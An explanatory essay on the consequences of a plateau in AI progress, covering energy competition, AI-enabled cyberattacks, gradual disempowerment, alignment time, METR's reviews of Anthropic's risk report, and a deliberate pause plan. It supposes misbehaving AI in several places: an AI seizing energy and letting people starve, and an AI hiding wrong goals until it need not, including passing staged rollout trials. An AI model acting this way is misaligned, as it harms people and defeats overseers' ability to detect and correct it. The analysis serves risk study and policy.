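If chips are scarce, the AI can pay the person anything between $5 and $81, and both of them gain. If energy is scarce, the AI won't pay more than $22, which doesn't cover the cost of the person's energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would then fail and that the AI would have a strong incentive to take the energy and let people starve.

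They suggest that very capable AI could end an energy shortage by helping to develop fusion power. This argument is weakest for a long interval before superintelligence, because AI that stays near human level for years is less likely to provide that help. A shortage of either chips or electricity is possible, since Epoch AI expects both to limit training runs by 2030.

### Harmful uses and slow defences

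People can also use AI to attack other people. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Salib and Goldstein point out that capable AI would make attacks cheaper and remove the need to recruit experts who share the attackers' aims.

Even GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could break into some secure computer systems without a human expert. Salib and Goldstein judged in 2026 that the best models still couldn't disable the US power grid on their own, but that AI able to do so was almost certainly possible.

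The same abilities can help defenders. If a developer's unreleased model found a flaw in widely used software, or in the cryptography that protects the internet, the developer could warn its maintainers before attackers discovered the flaw.

Even then, companies would need time to update every computer. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines and can update only 50 a week, because each one has to stop work for the update. If attackers need two weeks to exploit a flaw, 900 machines will still be exposed. If AI cuts that to one week, the number rises only to 950. But if the company could update 500 machines a week, none would still be exposed after two weeks. Faster updates would therefore help more than slowing the attackers down slightly.

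This is a particular problem in mines and factories, where equipment can last 15 years or more and its manufacturer may close in the meantime. Defences against physical or biological attacks take even longer, because someone has to manufacture and distribute them.

But a plateau should gradually make software safer. If the models stopped improving, defenders could use the best ones to find and fix most of the flaws that attackers could find with the same models. At first, attackers would catch up, because downloadable models are only months behind the best. After that, the remaining weaknesses would be mainly in new software and in old machines that nobody could update.

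### Owners who no longer need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without an AI rebellion or any sudden advance. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote, choose what to buy and do work that these institutions need. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced workers, they would lose their wages and therefore much of their influence as customers.

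Governments could also have less reason to listen to their citizens if they got most of their money from taxing AI companies rather than wages. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The researchers think this could end in human extinction, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

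Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the people who own the AI. Owners have always needed workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to accept public education and other reforms. With capable AI and robots, they might try to reverse those reforms. Companies that controlled essential AI services could also cut off a whole country, much as a general strike can stop an economy. He presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome.

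How far workers' income would fall depends on how much AI automates outside the four sectors. Wages in those sectors are about 16% of US GDP by the earlier estimate, so losing all of them would reduce labour's share of GDP from 60% to 44%. If AI also did all cognitive work elsewhere, the share would fall to about 20%, assuming cognitive work is spread evenly across sectors.

Redistribution could make up for this loss. Suppose GDP doubled while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%. Total wages would fall from 60% to 40% of the original GDP, and a 10% tax on the doubled economy would cover the difference. It is harder to know whether people who had lost their bargaining power could make governments collect the tax and share it out.

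There are several reasons to doubt that people would lose this power:

- **Votes.** Pensioners don't work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Nobody knows whether this would continue if most voters had no work and AI also did the work of soldiers and police.
- **Scarce human work.** Salib and Goldstein note that when automation makes some products cheap, work that still needs people can become a larger part of the economy, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more efficient. Carvalho replies that people competing with AI may stop learning new skills and lose even the work they would have been good at.
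- **Strikes.** While automation is incomplete, the remaining workers can have a lot of power. If a port needs only 20 mechanics, those 20 can close it. But they would be bargaining for themselves, and thousands of former dockworkers would have no similar threat.

These objections are strongest if progress stalls while many essential jobs still need people, and weaker if AI and robots reach human level in nearly all work and stay there. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on wide automation but does not require superintelligence.

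### What a plateau could give people time to do

The same interval could make superintelligence safer by giving researchers time to work on alignment, which means making sure that AI pursues the goals its developers intend. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take more than a few months because some failures are hard to test for. For example, an AI that knows it has the wrong goals could behave well until it no longer needs to hide them. He also expects developers to have to stop and redo some of their training several times.

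Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the alignment problem even in a decade. He thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers at human level, each working 100 times as fast as a person. The extra years from a plateau would therefore be worth much less if models stalled before they could do good alignment research. Models that stalled at the level of the best human experts could help a lot, provided people could tell whether to trust them.

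More time would also help workers. If 3% of a sector's workforce retired each year and nobody replaced them, the workforce would shrink by 26% in ten years and 46% in 20. At that rate, a sector could halve its workforce over 20 years with few layoffs, but doing so in five years would require many. Legislators could use the extra time to decide how to tax AI-run factories and who is liable when they cause harm.

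### How far safety depends on limited ability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses whether Anthropic was right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

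Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

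Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut parts of the review, but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more of the company's data. It again found a low risk of catastrophe, this time from automated research, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

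If AI models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, a stall in progress would preserve some of that safety. But the harm a model can do also depends on what people connect it to. The same model could do more damage running thousands of trucks and power stations than writing code. The risk could therefore grow during a stall unless monitoring improved as companies gave the models more to control.

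### A deliberate plateau

Some people want governments to create a plateau on purpose. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan depends on joint regulation with China, because the US government can't control the situation while the race continues.

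Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A has four principles: slow the research, make it public, let other companies and countries catch up, and make it possible to undo the progress if the deal fails. Each country would regulate its own companies, and inspectors would check the other countries' data centres. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

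In the scenario, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. Robots build homes and make goods cheaply, and countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, but everyone receives a citizens' dividend. The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment.

The authors give Plan A or something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He still considers it better than the alternatives because he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions.

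A failed deal could make the situation worse, because companies would restart the race with 10 to 100 times as much computing power. If chip supply kept growing at its recent rate of 2.3-fold a year, it would increase tenfold in under three years and 100-fold in about five and a half. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down.

Shutting down those data centres would be difficult if they also ran farms, mines and freight, and only 8% of people had jobs. A government might accept the race to superintelligence rather than cut off its food supply. The plan would be easier to reverse if countries kept essential services running on older computers or trained people to take over. Both precautions would reduce the savings from automation.

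### The danger when progress resumes

An accidental plateau would have none of Plan A's inspections. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, warns that governments could become complacent. If predicted disasters didn't happen, politicians might stop trusting the people who had warned them, and companies might press for weaker rules to restart progress.

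Meanwhile, computers would keep getting cheaper and companies would keep adopting AI. Leicht expects that a new method could then improve very quickly and spread much faster than early language models did. Flaws in those early models did little damage because few people depended on them.

Automating the physical economy would make a long interval riskier. Automation spreads slowly at first because companies must buy trucks and robots, but once the machines are in place, a better model can reach all of them through a software update. If that model had a hidden flaw, it could affect mines, factories and freight at the same time. Companies could reduce the danger by updating a few sites first and keeping the old model available at the others, though an AI that hid its goals might pass such a trial.

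Leicht advises governments to train staff who can follow AI research and test new models, instead of writing rules based on one forecast. He also thinks AI safety campaigners should say in advance that progress may plateau, so that a few years of little progress don't make their other warnings look false.
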